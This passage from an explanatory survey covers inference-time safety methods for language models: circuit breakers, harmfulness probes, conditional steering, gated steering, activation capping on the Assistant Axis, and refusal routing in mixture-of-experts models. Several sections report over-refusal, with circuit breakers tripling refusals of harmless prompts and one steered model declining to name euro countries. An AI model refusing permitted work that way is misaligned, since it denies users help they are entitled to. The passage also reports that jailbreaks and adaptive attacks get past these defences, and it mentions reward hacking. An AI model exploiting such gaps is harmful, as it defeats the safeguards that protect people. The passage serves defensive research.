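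Rerouting itself is cheap. The researchers applied the harmful-text loss at layers 10 and 20, and training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

### Results on harmful requests

The main tests used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, both in plain form and under nine attacks. MT-Bench rates conversation from 1 to 10, and the last row gives the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

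| Measure | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, no attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Worst condition | 95.0% | 23.3% | 91.2% | 9.6% |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

Harmful answers fell by about 90% in both models, and benchmark scores dropped only slightly. A version of Mistral trained against one attack did worse overall, answering 31.7% of harmful requests on average.

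The researchers removed training examples that closely resembled HarmBench's requests, but chose the training settings using a separate part of the benchmark. The test is therefore a fair check on new requests, but a less fair one on new kinds of attack.

The method also worked on a model that accepts images. Across 133 harmful combinations of image and text, compliance fell from 77.4% to 2.3%, or from 91.0% to 14.3% when the images were adversarial. An instruction to avoid harmful replies lowered the 77.4% rate to 12.0% but gave no protection against the adversarial images. In a test with 100 requests for an AI agent to take harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email, compliance fell from 58% to 8%.

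Training on one category of harm gave the best protection against that category. Broad categories such as illegal activities helped with other harms more than narrow ones such as cybercrime did. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness directions differ between kinds of harm. A model could therefore lack protection against a kind of harm missing from its training examples.

*AnchorRep* (2026) casts some doubt on exactly how much circuit breakers reduce capability. It reports that the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B that Zou and colleagues released scored 0.76 points higher on MT-Bench than the original model, which is surprising for safety training. When the researchers retrained the model from the official recipe, it scored 0.18 points lower than the original. They didn't investigate why the results differed. Llama itself graded these answers, so the scores aren't comparable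 with those in the table, but a loss of 0.18 is still small.

### Changes in direction and size

To check that training had the intended effect, Zou and colleagues gave the original and modified models the beginning of a harmful answer and compared their internal states token by token. In Llama, the states stayed similar at layer 5, which comes before the first layer where the loss applied. From layer 10, their cosine similarity changed sharply while the model was still processing the harmful opening.

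The states also often became much larger, although the training loss didn't reward this. The increase could add to the disruption because the residual stream is rescaled before each layer. If the stream becomes ten times as long, any part of it that hasn't changed has only a tenth of its former strength after rescaling. The researchers didn't test whether this contributes to the effect.

In one example with Mistral, the disruption began only after the model had started writing. The direction of its internal states changed slightly, while their size rose sharply in later layers. Zou and colleagues report that under attack, the model often starts a harmful answer, then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything useful.

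These measurements cover only three prompts, and they show that disruption and interrupted answers occur together, but not that the disruption causes the interruptions. A stronger test would restore the original states at layers 10 and 20 and check whether the harmful answer resumes.

### Reading the states instead of changing them

If harmful output can be detected from a model's internal states, a developer could stop the output without changing those states. Zou and colleagues tested this with harmfulness probes trained on the same harmful and ordinary texts. A probe checks the model's activations at every token of the reply. If it flags any token, the software stops generation and substitutes a refusal.

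They tested a linear probe and a small neural network, and set the thresholds so that each refused about as many harmless requests from real users as the circuit-breaker model did. The table shows the share of harmful requests answered, averaged over five of the ten conditions.

| Model | No added safeguard | Linear probe | Neural network probe | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
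| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

The neural network probe performed nearly as well as circuit breakers in Mistral, and better in two of the five conditions. Probes therefore provide much of the same benefit without changing the model. An outside critic had predicted that probes would fully match circuit breakers, but withdrew the prediction after running experiments with the released code.

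The attacks targeted the model and not the probe, which gives the probes an advantage in this comparison. Circuit breakers may also have an advantage, because the two methods were matched on false refusals of everyday requests. Circuit breakers refuse many harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the probes may refuse fewer of these.

A probe that checks every token needs a very low false-alarm rate, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the length of the reply.

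Later studies disagree about how often probes interrupt harmless replies. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports almost no false refusals from its own check during generation, on seven ordinary benchmarks and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain sensitive words. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), 26% of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered when a probe monitored a middle layer, compared with 8% when the same model had no safeguard. The two studies used different prompts and probes, so neither result is a general error rate.

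Linear probes on a model's activations have a clear advantage: they require almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that these probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. A developer can also adjust a probe's threshold without retraining the model, and the user gets a clear message instead of broken text.

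### Harmless requests

Zou and colleagues measured false refusals on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted broken text as well as ordinary refusals. After circuit-breaker training, the rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from the same year, refused 20.6% of the requests.

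*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an outside test from 2024, reported a much less favourable result. Circuit-breaker training raised Llama's refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to trigger refusals.

Both results seem to be right. In the online discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one of the testers repeated the WildChat measurement and got similar figures. Most everyday requests are far from the boundary between harmless and harmful, so a model can handle them well and still refuse many requests close to it. For example, the modified Llama refused to help someone who had Covid, could barely breathe, and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". Another participant pointed out that the model also recognised harmful requests that contained no suspicious words, so it wasn't just reacting to those words.

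Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off more thoroughly in *X-Boundary*. They trained circuit breakers on harmful multi-turn conversations, which the original study hadn't covered, and tested three models. The table shows harmful replies averaged over three attacks and false refusals averaged over four sets of harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmful replies | False refusals | General knowledge (MMLU) |
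|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% → 9.0% | 9.4% → 34.8% | 68.3 → 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.2% → 11.0% | 8.2% → 31.1% | 74.3 → 74.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% → 12.8% | 12.1% → 45.6% | 60.0 → 59.9 |

The models' general knowledge hardly changed, but false refusals more than tripled in every model, so capability benchmarks don't measure most of the damage. The models may also give fewer harmful replies partly because they became more cautious about everything that sounds dangerous.

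Lu and colleagues attribute the false refusals to the similarity between the model's internal states on borderline and harmful requests. For example, a question about how methamphetamine harms the body is harmless, but the model's state on it is close to its state on harmful requests about the drug. Training that disrupts the harmful state therefore tends to disrupt nearby harmless ones too.

The paper's own method, X-Boundary, adds a third loss that separates the two groups. In Llama, it reduced false refusals from 34.8% to 14.8% while harmful replies stayed at about 9%. Better training can therefore avoid many of the extra false refusals, although 14.8% is still above the original model's 9.4%.

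*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that circuit breakers caused fewer false refusals than two kinds of refusal training in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. On its test, Llama 3 8B refused 16.5% of harmless requests with circuit breakers, 39.5% after refusal training and 20.0% after an augmented version of that training. The less favourable results come from comparisons with models that had no additional safety training, so they don't conflict with these. Circuit breakers make a model more cautious, but perhaps less so than some other methods that give similar protection.

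### Attackers who adapt

Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers gave strong protection against attacks not used in training. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated circuit breakers and 11 other defences against attackers who adapt to the defence, and found that none was robust. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reviews earlier work that found the same for circuit breakers and other defences that rely on internal states.

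Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with methods that train a model on known attacks. Zou and colleagues describe their method somewhat differently, saying that it trains on harmful text and was meant to work against any attack. The results count against that claim under either description. If every harmful answer had to pass through the states that training disrupts, changing the prompt wouldn't help an attacker. The model must therefore be able to produce some harmful answers through states that the training doesn't reach or doesn't disrupt enough.

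These evaluations assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how difficult each defence was to defeat. Circuit breakers could still make attacks require more resources, or stop people who only try methods they found online. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* also found weaknesses but still called the method a major step forward.

In 2024, before the larger re-evaluation, a member of the original team responded to early criticism by saying that the team had never claimed to have ended jailbreaks, and that the improvement was in making them harder to find. The team member also contrasted unlearning, which tries to delete a concept, with circuit breaking, which puts an internal tripwire around it. The tripwire description is more accurate than the paper's, which is that the method removes a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. The material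 the model would need for a harmful answer may still be in its weights, and the protection depends on the tripwire going off.

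## Activation steering with conditions and limits

Circuit breakers depend on extra training, but activation steering needs no change to a model's weights. In its simplest form, constant steering, software adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Researchers usually calculate $v$ as a difference of averages, as they do for the refusal direction.

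The formula shifts harmless and harmful requests by the same amount because it doesn't depend on the content of the text. Suppose that $v$ has length 1 and a model refuses whenever the component of $h$ along it exceeds 4. Harmful requests have components between 1 and 6, and harmless ones between −2 and 2. To make the model refuse the harmful request at 1, $\alpha$ has to be more than 3. That also moves the harmless request at 2 past 5, so the model refuses it too. If $\alpha$ is 2 or less, the model refuses no harmless requests but still answers the harmful ones with the smallest components.

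In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added a refusal vector to a small version of Qwen 1.5, which then declined to name two countries that use the euro.

### Steering only when a condition is met

Lee and colleagues proposed conditional activation steering (CAST), which uses two vectors. The behaviour vector $v$ changes the reply, and a condition vector $c$ determines whether to apply it:

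$$h' = h + f\big(\text{sim}(h,\ \text{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v$$

The projection $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and sim is cosine similarity. The function $f$ is 1 when the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. If $h$ is $(3, 4)$ and $c$ is $(1, 0)$, the projection is $(3, 0)$ and the similarity is $9/(5 \times 3) = 0.6$. With a rule that steers above 0.5, the software adds the vector. (In practice, Lee and colleagues apply another function to the projection first, to make the results more predictable.)

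The behaviour vector came from 100 ordinary instructions, each combined with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a helpful reply. For the condition vector, the researchers paired 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts from 45 categories with random harmless instructions. They then searched for the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold (above or below) that best separated the two groups. In the Hermes 2 Pro model, the best rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. The condition vector therefore only has to be a direction along which the two groups of prompts differ, and it doesn't have to point towards harm.

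Once the condition is met, the software keeps adding the behaviour vector for the rest of the reply. The table shows refusals on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that weren't in the training data.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

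For comparison, Llama 2 13B, which had extensive safety training, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. CAST brought three models with weak safeguards close to these rates without fine-tuning.

But this was a fairly easy test. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that also supplied the harmless training examples, and most would be easy to tell from harmful requests. Circuit breakers looked much better on everyday requests than on harmless ones that sound dangerous, and the same could be true of CAST.

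A developer can combine several conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which could be useful for a health assistant. This restriction also worked on subjects missing from the training data, such as gambling, because the model refuses anything that doesn't resemble the permitted subject. The restriction worked less well when the permitted subject was similar to the others. Restricting a model to legal opinions let through more unrelated requests than restricting it to hate speech did.

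CAST can fail because the condition misses a harmful request or because the vector doesn't have the intended effect. If the condition catches 80% of harmful requests and the vector produces a refusal in 95% of those, the model refuses only 76% of harmful requests. A stronger vector can't recover the 20% that the condition misses. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports this problem with toxic text. In Gemma 2 2B, CAST's condition often wasn't met, so CAST reduced toxicity only slightly, although it didn't harm the model's other abilities. It did harm them in a small Qwen 2.5 model. The method proposed in the same paper scales the vector by the output of a trained probe, so it steers less when the probe is uncertain. *GAPS* (2026) is more selective, turning steering on or off separately for each dimension of the residual stream.

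CAST's condition serves much the same purpose as the harmfulness probes that Zou and colleagues compared with circuit breakers. Substituting a fixed refusal, as they did with the probes, is simpler than steering and can't produce a partial refusal. Steering makes more sense when no fixed text would work, such as when a developer wants a model to still answer the question but with less flattery or hostility.

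### Gates that adjust the strength

Most recent gates adjust the strength of steering instead of switching it on and off. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, calculate a new strength for each token at every layer $\ell$:

$$\alpha_\ell = w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell, \qquad h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha_\ell d_\ell$$

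The steering direction $d_\ell$ stays fixed, and training adjusts only $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. If $b_\ell$ is 4 and $w_\ell \cdot h_\ell$ is −1.5, the gate adds 2.5 units of the direction. The gate can therefore learn to add less when the text already has the desired trait.

Training raises the probability of example replies that show the trait. This objective alone tended to produce gates that added almost nothing, so the researchers also penalised steering strengths far from the best constant strength. Results were much worse without the penalty.

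This kind of gate controls how much steering a reply gets after a developer has decided to steer, while CAST's gate determines whether to steer at all. All its training examples show the trait, so it doesn't learn to stay at zero when the trait is unwanted. Someone who wanted a model to refuse only harmful requests would still need a separate condition, or training examples of harmless requests with helpful answers.

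Gurgurov and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on nine languages and seven traits, such as formality, humour and toxicity, steering each trait in both directions. When they steered a single language or trait, the gates scored higher than constant steering in every model, by 1.3 to 21.9 points out of 100, and higher than a written instruction in seven of the nine models.

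The difference was larger when the model had to both use a given language and show a given trait. Constant steering scored 49.6, an instruction 72.4, and gates trained together 82.5. Gates trained separately scored only 64.8, because each one then received a residual stream that the other had already changed. The score is a harmonic mean, so one low component lowers it sharply. For example, 90 for language and 30 for the trait would give 45.

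To measure the cost, the researchers gave two steered Llama models four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Without steering, average accuracy was 70.7%.

| Number of things steered | Constant strength | Contextual gates |
|---|---|---|
| One | 62.3% | 68.1% |
| Two | 41.6% | 63.9% |
| Three | 39.2% | 61.2% |

Gates avoid most of the damage from constant steering. Even with gates, steering for two things at once lowered performance by about 7 percentage points, which a developer would notice in most products.

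### The Assistant Axis

Software can also change the residual stream only when its component along some direction leaves a normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis*, using a direction that separates a chat model's usual character, the helpful assistant, from other characters it can play. Many jailbreaks ask a model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. Models can also slip out of their usual character in long conversations without anyone intending it.

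To find the direction, the researchers listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost. A language model wrote five instructions for each role, along with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each generated 1,200 replies per role, one for every combination of instruction and question. Another model judged whether each reply stayed in character.

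For each role, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the replies. They did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally. At each layer, the Assistant Axis is the difference between the default average and the mean of the role averages:

$$v = \mu_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mu_r$$

Here $R$ is the number of roles that the model played fully, without mentioning that it was an AI.

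Subtracting one average from another always gives a direction, even if that direction doesn't correspond to anything the model represents. Lu and colleagues therefore looked separately for the direction along which the roles varied most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultant and reviewer, with the default assistant near one end. At the middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the Assistant Axis. The characters therefore differ inside the models mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

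Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to claim human names and life stories. Qwen, playing an economist, normally named Alibaba as its developer when asked where it came from, but with this steering it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Steering towards the assistant end made character-based jailbreaks less successful.

The axis doesn't measure harm, though. In one experiment, models replied in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more likely a harmful answer became, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant end, so a limit along the axis restrains both, even though models gave many more harmful answers as the demon.

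Ordinary conversations can also move a model along the axis. Coding and most writing tasks kept it near the assistant end. It drifted away from that end in simulated conversations about a user's emotional problems or about whether the model was conscious. It also drifted away when asked to write in a particular author's voice, which is usually a harmless request.

### A floor on the projection

Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. At each chosen layer, it changes the residual stream as follows:

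$$h' = h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far $h$ extends along the axis, and $\tau$ is the threshold. If $v$ has length 1, the new projection is the larger of the old projection and $\tau$.

With a floor of 2, a projection of 3.1 gives $\min(1.1, 0) = 0$, so the activation doesn't change. A projection of 0.5 gives $\min(-1.5, 0) = -1.5$, and subtracting $-1.5v$ raises the projection to 2. Constant steering with a strength of 1.5 would also raise the second projection to 2, but it would raise the first one too.

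| Projection before | After constant steering of 1.5 | After a floor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the floor makes a larger correction than constant steering does, because the projection has further to go.

The name is slightly confusing, since a cap is normally an upper limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) distinguishes caps from floors, or lower limits. It uses caps to reduce thoughts about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. It uses a floor to make a model refer to its developer's written rules while it reasons. A cap is suitable when a direction represents something unwanted, and a floor when it represents something the model should keep.

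To choose the threshold, Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 replies, some written as the default assistant and many as other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the minimum. The 25th best balanced reducing harmful replies with preserving the model's abilities.

They also report that this value is close to the average projection of the default assistant's replies. Projections vary around that average, so the floor will often raise activations in ordinary replies as well as in those outside the normal range. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes capping as a light-touch intervention that leaves most behaviour alone. The corrections to ordinary replies may be small enough to fit that description.

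The researchers applied capping to every token in Qwen and Llama, but not in Gemma. They capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. Self-repair could be one reason, and it is partly why Gurgurov and colleagues steer at every layer.

### Fewer harmful replies, with abilities preserved

The main test used 1,100 prompts that asked the models to adopt a harmful character. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved some scores slightly. Anthropic's summary of the study gives a lower figure of roughly 50% for the reduction in harmful replies.

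Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the study's three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave success rates of 26% to 35%. When the models received the same harmful questions without a jailbreak, they gave harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Capping therefore prevents many of the harmful answers that these jailbreaks cause, but doesn't restore the models' normal level of safety.

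The researchers also chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these tests, so the reduction could be smaller on new prompts. The jailbreaks came from an existing collection and had not been adapted to get around capping. Circuit breakers also did well on fixed attacks, but did worse when Nasr and colleagues tested them against attackers who adapt.

The finding on abilities is limited as well, because none of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, where a floor on the Assistant Axis seems most likely to cause problems. The result also depended on the software that ran the models. In a related experiment with faster software, scores were 2% to 3% lower and capping appeared to reduce performance more, so losses of a few percent would be hard to measure reliably.

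Lu and colleagues also replayed several long conversations with capping. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they had discovered a new kind of mind in the model. Uncapped Qwen encouraged the belief, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried, while the capped version hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. In another, uncapped Llama drifted into the role of companion to a distressed user and then failed to recognise a crisis. The capped version recognised the distress and encouraged contact with other people.

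These cases show a kind of protection that a filter for harmful requests might not give, because the users never asked for anything forbidden. But there are only a few such cases, and the replays kept the user's messages fixed, while a real user would have responded to the different replies.

### The same floor in other languages

Setting a fixed floor means assuming the normal range is the same in every conversation. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) checked this assumption in Qwen3-32B by calculating a separate axis for each of 31 languages.

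The English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.911 with the Spanish one but only 0.378 with the Swahili one. Repeating the calculation gave axes with a similarity to the original of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so sampling noise doesn't explain the gap. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes that were less like the English one.

Yoo and colleagues then measured the model's average default state in each language along the English axis. Only the English average was above the floor calibrated on English. Capping is meant to leave normal replies alone, but in the other 30 languages it would raise the model's default state, with the largest increases in the languages with the least text.

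It is less clear whether this would do harm. Yoo and colleagues measured where the default states lie, but didn't report how capped replies in those languages read. A default state nearer the role-playing end might even be part of why models are less safe in those languages, in which case raising it could help. Yoo and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold separately for each language.

The choice of axis mattered less than the choice of threshold. In a test across nine languages, constant steering towards the assistant end cut clearly harmful answers to a jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9%. Steering in the opposite direction increased harmful answers, and in that case a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more of them than the English axis, a small but statistically reliable difference. A language model translated all the prompts, and no person checked the translations.

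### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering one behaviour often changes others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how often this happens in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They listed 67 behaviours, from explaining code to disclosing uncertainty, and found vectors that reliably changed 47 to 52 of them, depending on the model. They then steered with each vector at five strengths, and another language model rated every reply from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

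Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of strengths, while random vectors changed the ratings by about 0.007. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards taking the initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine. Safety behaviours may therefore be easier to isolate than general habits of style, but this is one comparison in one model.

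About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which vectors either increased elaboration, explanation and initiative while reducing brevity, or did the reverse. A developer who steers for shorter answers could easily also get less careful explanations.

The similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors weakly predicts how steering towards one affects the other. The best version of this measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects can depend on which behaviour is steered, while cosine similarity is the same in either order and so can't predict both effects. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26%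 of cases.

As a safety check, some researchers compare a new steering vector with the refusal direction and treat low similarity as a sign that the vector won't weaken refusals. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusals.

They had more success predicting how a change passes through the later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. When the method flagged a side effect as large, it correctly predicted whether the effect was an increase or a decrease 68% to 78% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide what to test first, but not to replace testing.

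### How far a model can be steered

Stronger steering usually has worse side effects, so a developer might look for the strongest setting that keeps the damage acceptable. Raj (2026) turned this into a rule in *How Far Can You Steer?* and checked whether the chosen settings held up on new data. The study covered seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

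For each behaviour, Raj selected the strength with the largest effect $G$ that satisfied a limit on lost accuracy:

$$\max_\alpha\ G(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

Here $L_k$ is a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$ (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval), and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss. The three benchmarks covered general knowledge, school science and common sense. If the estimates at some strength are −0.4, −1.2 and −3.5 percentage points, the −3.5 rules out that strength under a 3-point limit but not under a 5-point limit.

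Raj then tested each chosen setting on new questions without adjusting it. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and met the limit.

| Largest acceptable loss | Settings that passed on new data |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 76.8% |

The effects on behaviour carried over well, so the main problem was maintaining the promised accuracy. Some failures at the strictest limit may be due to chance. If steering changes 3% of 1,500 answers, improving half of them and worsening the other half, average accuracy stays the same, but the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy is 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points below zero.

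Some settings that passed still reduced abilities that the three benchmarks didn't cover, and the effects didn't always carry over from choosing between two answers to writing freely. A developer can therefore set a limit on damage only for the abilities they measure.

### Steering compared with an instruction

The main alternative to steering is an instruction in the prompt, which is easy to add and needs no access to the model's activations. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two with the SteerScope evaluation suite. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method had to make the model express a given concept, and the researchers combined eleven measures of lost fluency, ability and safety into one score for side effects.

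In both models, no activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. The methods that came closest generally used trained interventions, and those that used only a difference of averages did worse.

Prompting also transferred better to other languages. The table shows results for three methods in the 2B model. Both measures range from 0 to 2, and the researchers trained the steering methods on English.

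| Method | Gain in concept expression, English | Lost relevance, English | Lost relevance, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Learned steering with a gate (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Replies steered with A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than prompted replies did, but they strayed much further from the question. Steering can still be useful when a developer needs a stronger effect than an instruction can give, or wants to adjust the strength gradually.

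SteerScope measures how well a method adds a concept, so it is weaker evidence about how well a method keeps one out. However, instructions also did better than steering in the Taboo experiment.

The result seems to conflict with that of Gurgurov and colleagues, whose gates beat prompting in most models. Both studies included the same two Gemma models but tested different gates. Gurgurov and colleagues scored only the desired trait and the relevance of the reply, and compared the steered model's knowledge with the unsteered model's rather than the prompted model's. SteerScope measured many more kinds of damage. Running the contextual gates through SteerScope would show which difference explains the conflict.

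### Which methods the benchmarks cover

Most of this evidence on reliability is about steering without a condition or a limit. Ong et al. and Raj tested only constant steering. SteerScope included A-PSR, which varies the steering strength from token to token, but not CAST, the contextual gates or activation capping. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of collateral damage, includes both CAST and constant steering with the same refusal vector and strength, so any difference between their results should come from the condition.

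CAST adds no steering vector when its condition isn't met, so it can't cause side effects. When the condition is met, CAST adds the same vector as constant steering, with the same side effects. These hardly matter for refusals if the condition is accurate, because a model declining a request doesn't need to be good at mathematics. They matter more for a trait such as politeness, where the steered reply still has to be correct.

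Capping is harder to judge from these studies because none of them measured a wide range of behaviours under it, as Ong and colleagues did for constant steering. Capping adds a variable amount, and only when a conversation falls below the floor, so its side effects should depend on how often and how far that happens.

### Use in deployed models

Lu and colleagues, who developed capping, say that putting such interventions into production remains an open challenge, along with alternatives such as steering during training. Anthropic released a public tool for comparing a capped and an uncapped model, but described it as a research demo. The capped models were Qwen and Llama, not Anthropic's own. Lee and colleagues, most of whom worked at IBM, published their software for conditional steering and suggested content moderation as a use, but their paper reports experiments, not use in a product.

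Lu and colleagues tested only dense, non-frontier models without reasoning training, and say the work needs repeating on reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models. A threshold calibrated on one model may not suit another, and fine-tuning could shift the activations the threshold depends on, so developers would probably have to recalibrate it after each update.

All these methods also require whoever runs the model to apply them, because the vectors, gates and floors are part of the software around the model, not its weights. A company that serves a model through its own website can apply them to every conversation, and can change or remove them in minutes. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them.

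Lu and colleagues also suggest using the axis only to monitor whether a model is drifting from its usual character. Like the harmfulness probes, such a monitor would have none of the side effects of steering.

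## Expert routers and removable network regions

Some designs build the gate into the network, whereas steering relies on software around the model. Other designs confine unwanted material to one region of the network during training, so that a developer can delete that region before release.

### How a router chooses experts

The most common built-in gate is the router of a mixture-of-experts model. These models replace the single feed-forward layer with many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and the router sends each token to a few of them. It multiplies the residual stream $x$ by a learned matrix and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

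$$r = W_r x, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(r), \qquad y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and the sum includes only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. In many models, the weights $g_i$ are the probabilities of the chosen experts, rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a layer has four experts, uses two per token, and scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a particular token. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The layer runs the first two experts, rescales their weights to 73% and 27%, and adds their weighted outputs. The other two contribute nothing, whereas the sigmoid gates in an LSTM never reach exactly zero.

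Closing an expert is a weak way to block unwanted outputs because attention heads and earlier layers write to the residual stream too, and their contributions bypass the experts. The router also learns whatever choices help the model predict text, and those choices may not separate safe from unsafe behaviour.

### Experts that look specific to harmful prompts

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, checked whether routers make this separation in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. They gave each model 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and recorded which expert the router ranked first in each layer for the last five tokens. They then compared how often each expert $e$ came first:

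$$\text{diff}_e = f_e(\text{harmful}) - f_e(\text{harmless})$$

An expert that ranks first for 30% of the tokens in harmful prompts and 5% in harmless ones has a difference of 0.25. In GPT-OSS, the difference was close to zero for most experts but large for a few. Earlier researchers had called experts like these "safety experts".

However, GPT-OSS uses four of the 32 experts in a layer for each token. On average, the four together receive 15% of the routing probability, barely more than the 12.5% they would get from an even split. The top-ranked expert has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so ranking first makes little difference. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four, the entropy of the routing frequencies (a measure of how evenly they are spread) rose by 38%, and most of the apparent concentration disappeared.

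Part of that rise is automatic, because counting four experts per token spreads the counts more widely than counting one. The router's choice still matters when the weights are nearly equal, since the other 28 experts contribute nothing.

A steering test gives more direct evidence. The researchers calculated refusal directions from the outputs of single experts and measured how well each direction controlled refusal. If the large routing differences mark the experts behind refusal, directions from those experts should work better than directions from randomly chosen ones. They did in GPT-OSS, where the average effect was 32%, compared with 12% for random experts, when the prompt contained no safety instructions. OLMoE showed no reliable difference. In Mixtral, the random experts had the larger average effect whenever the prompt included safety instructions.

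Individual experts carry a lot of the refusal signal. Averaged over all models and prompts, the best direction from a single expert with a large routing difference reproduced 78% of the effect of steering the whole residual stream. The figure was 54% when the expert had to come from the layer where whole-stream steering worked best. Refusal therefore seems to be spread across several layers and to depend partly on components other than the experts.

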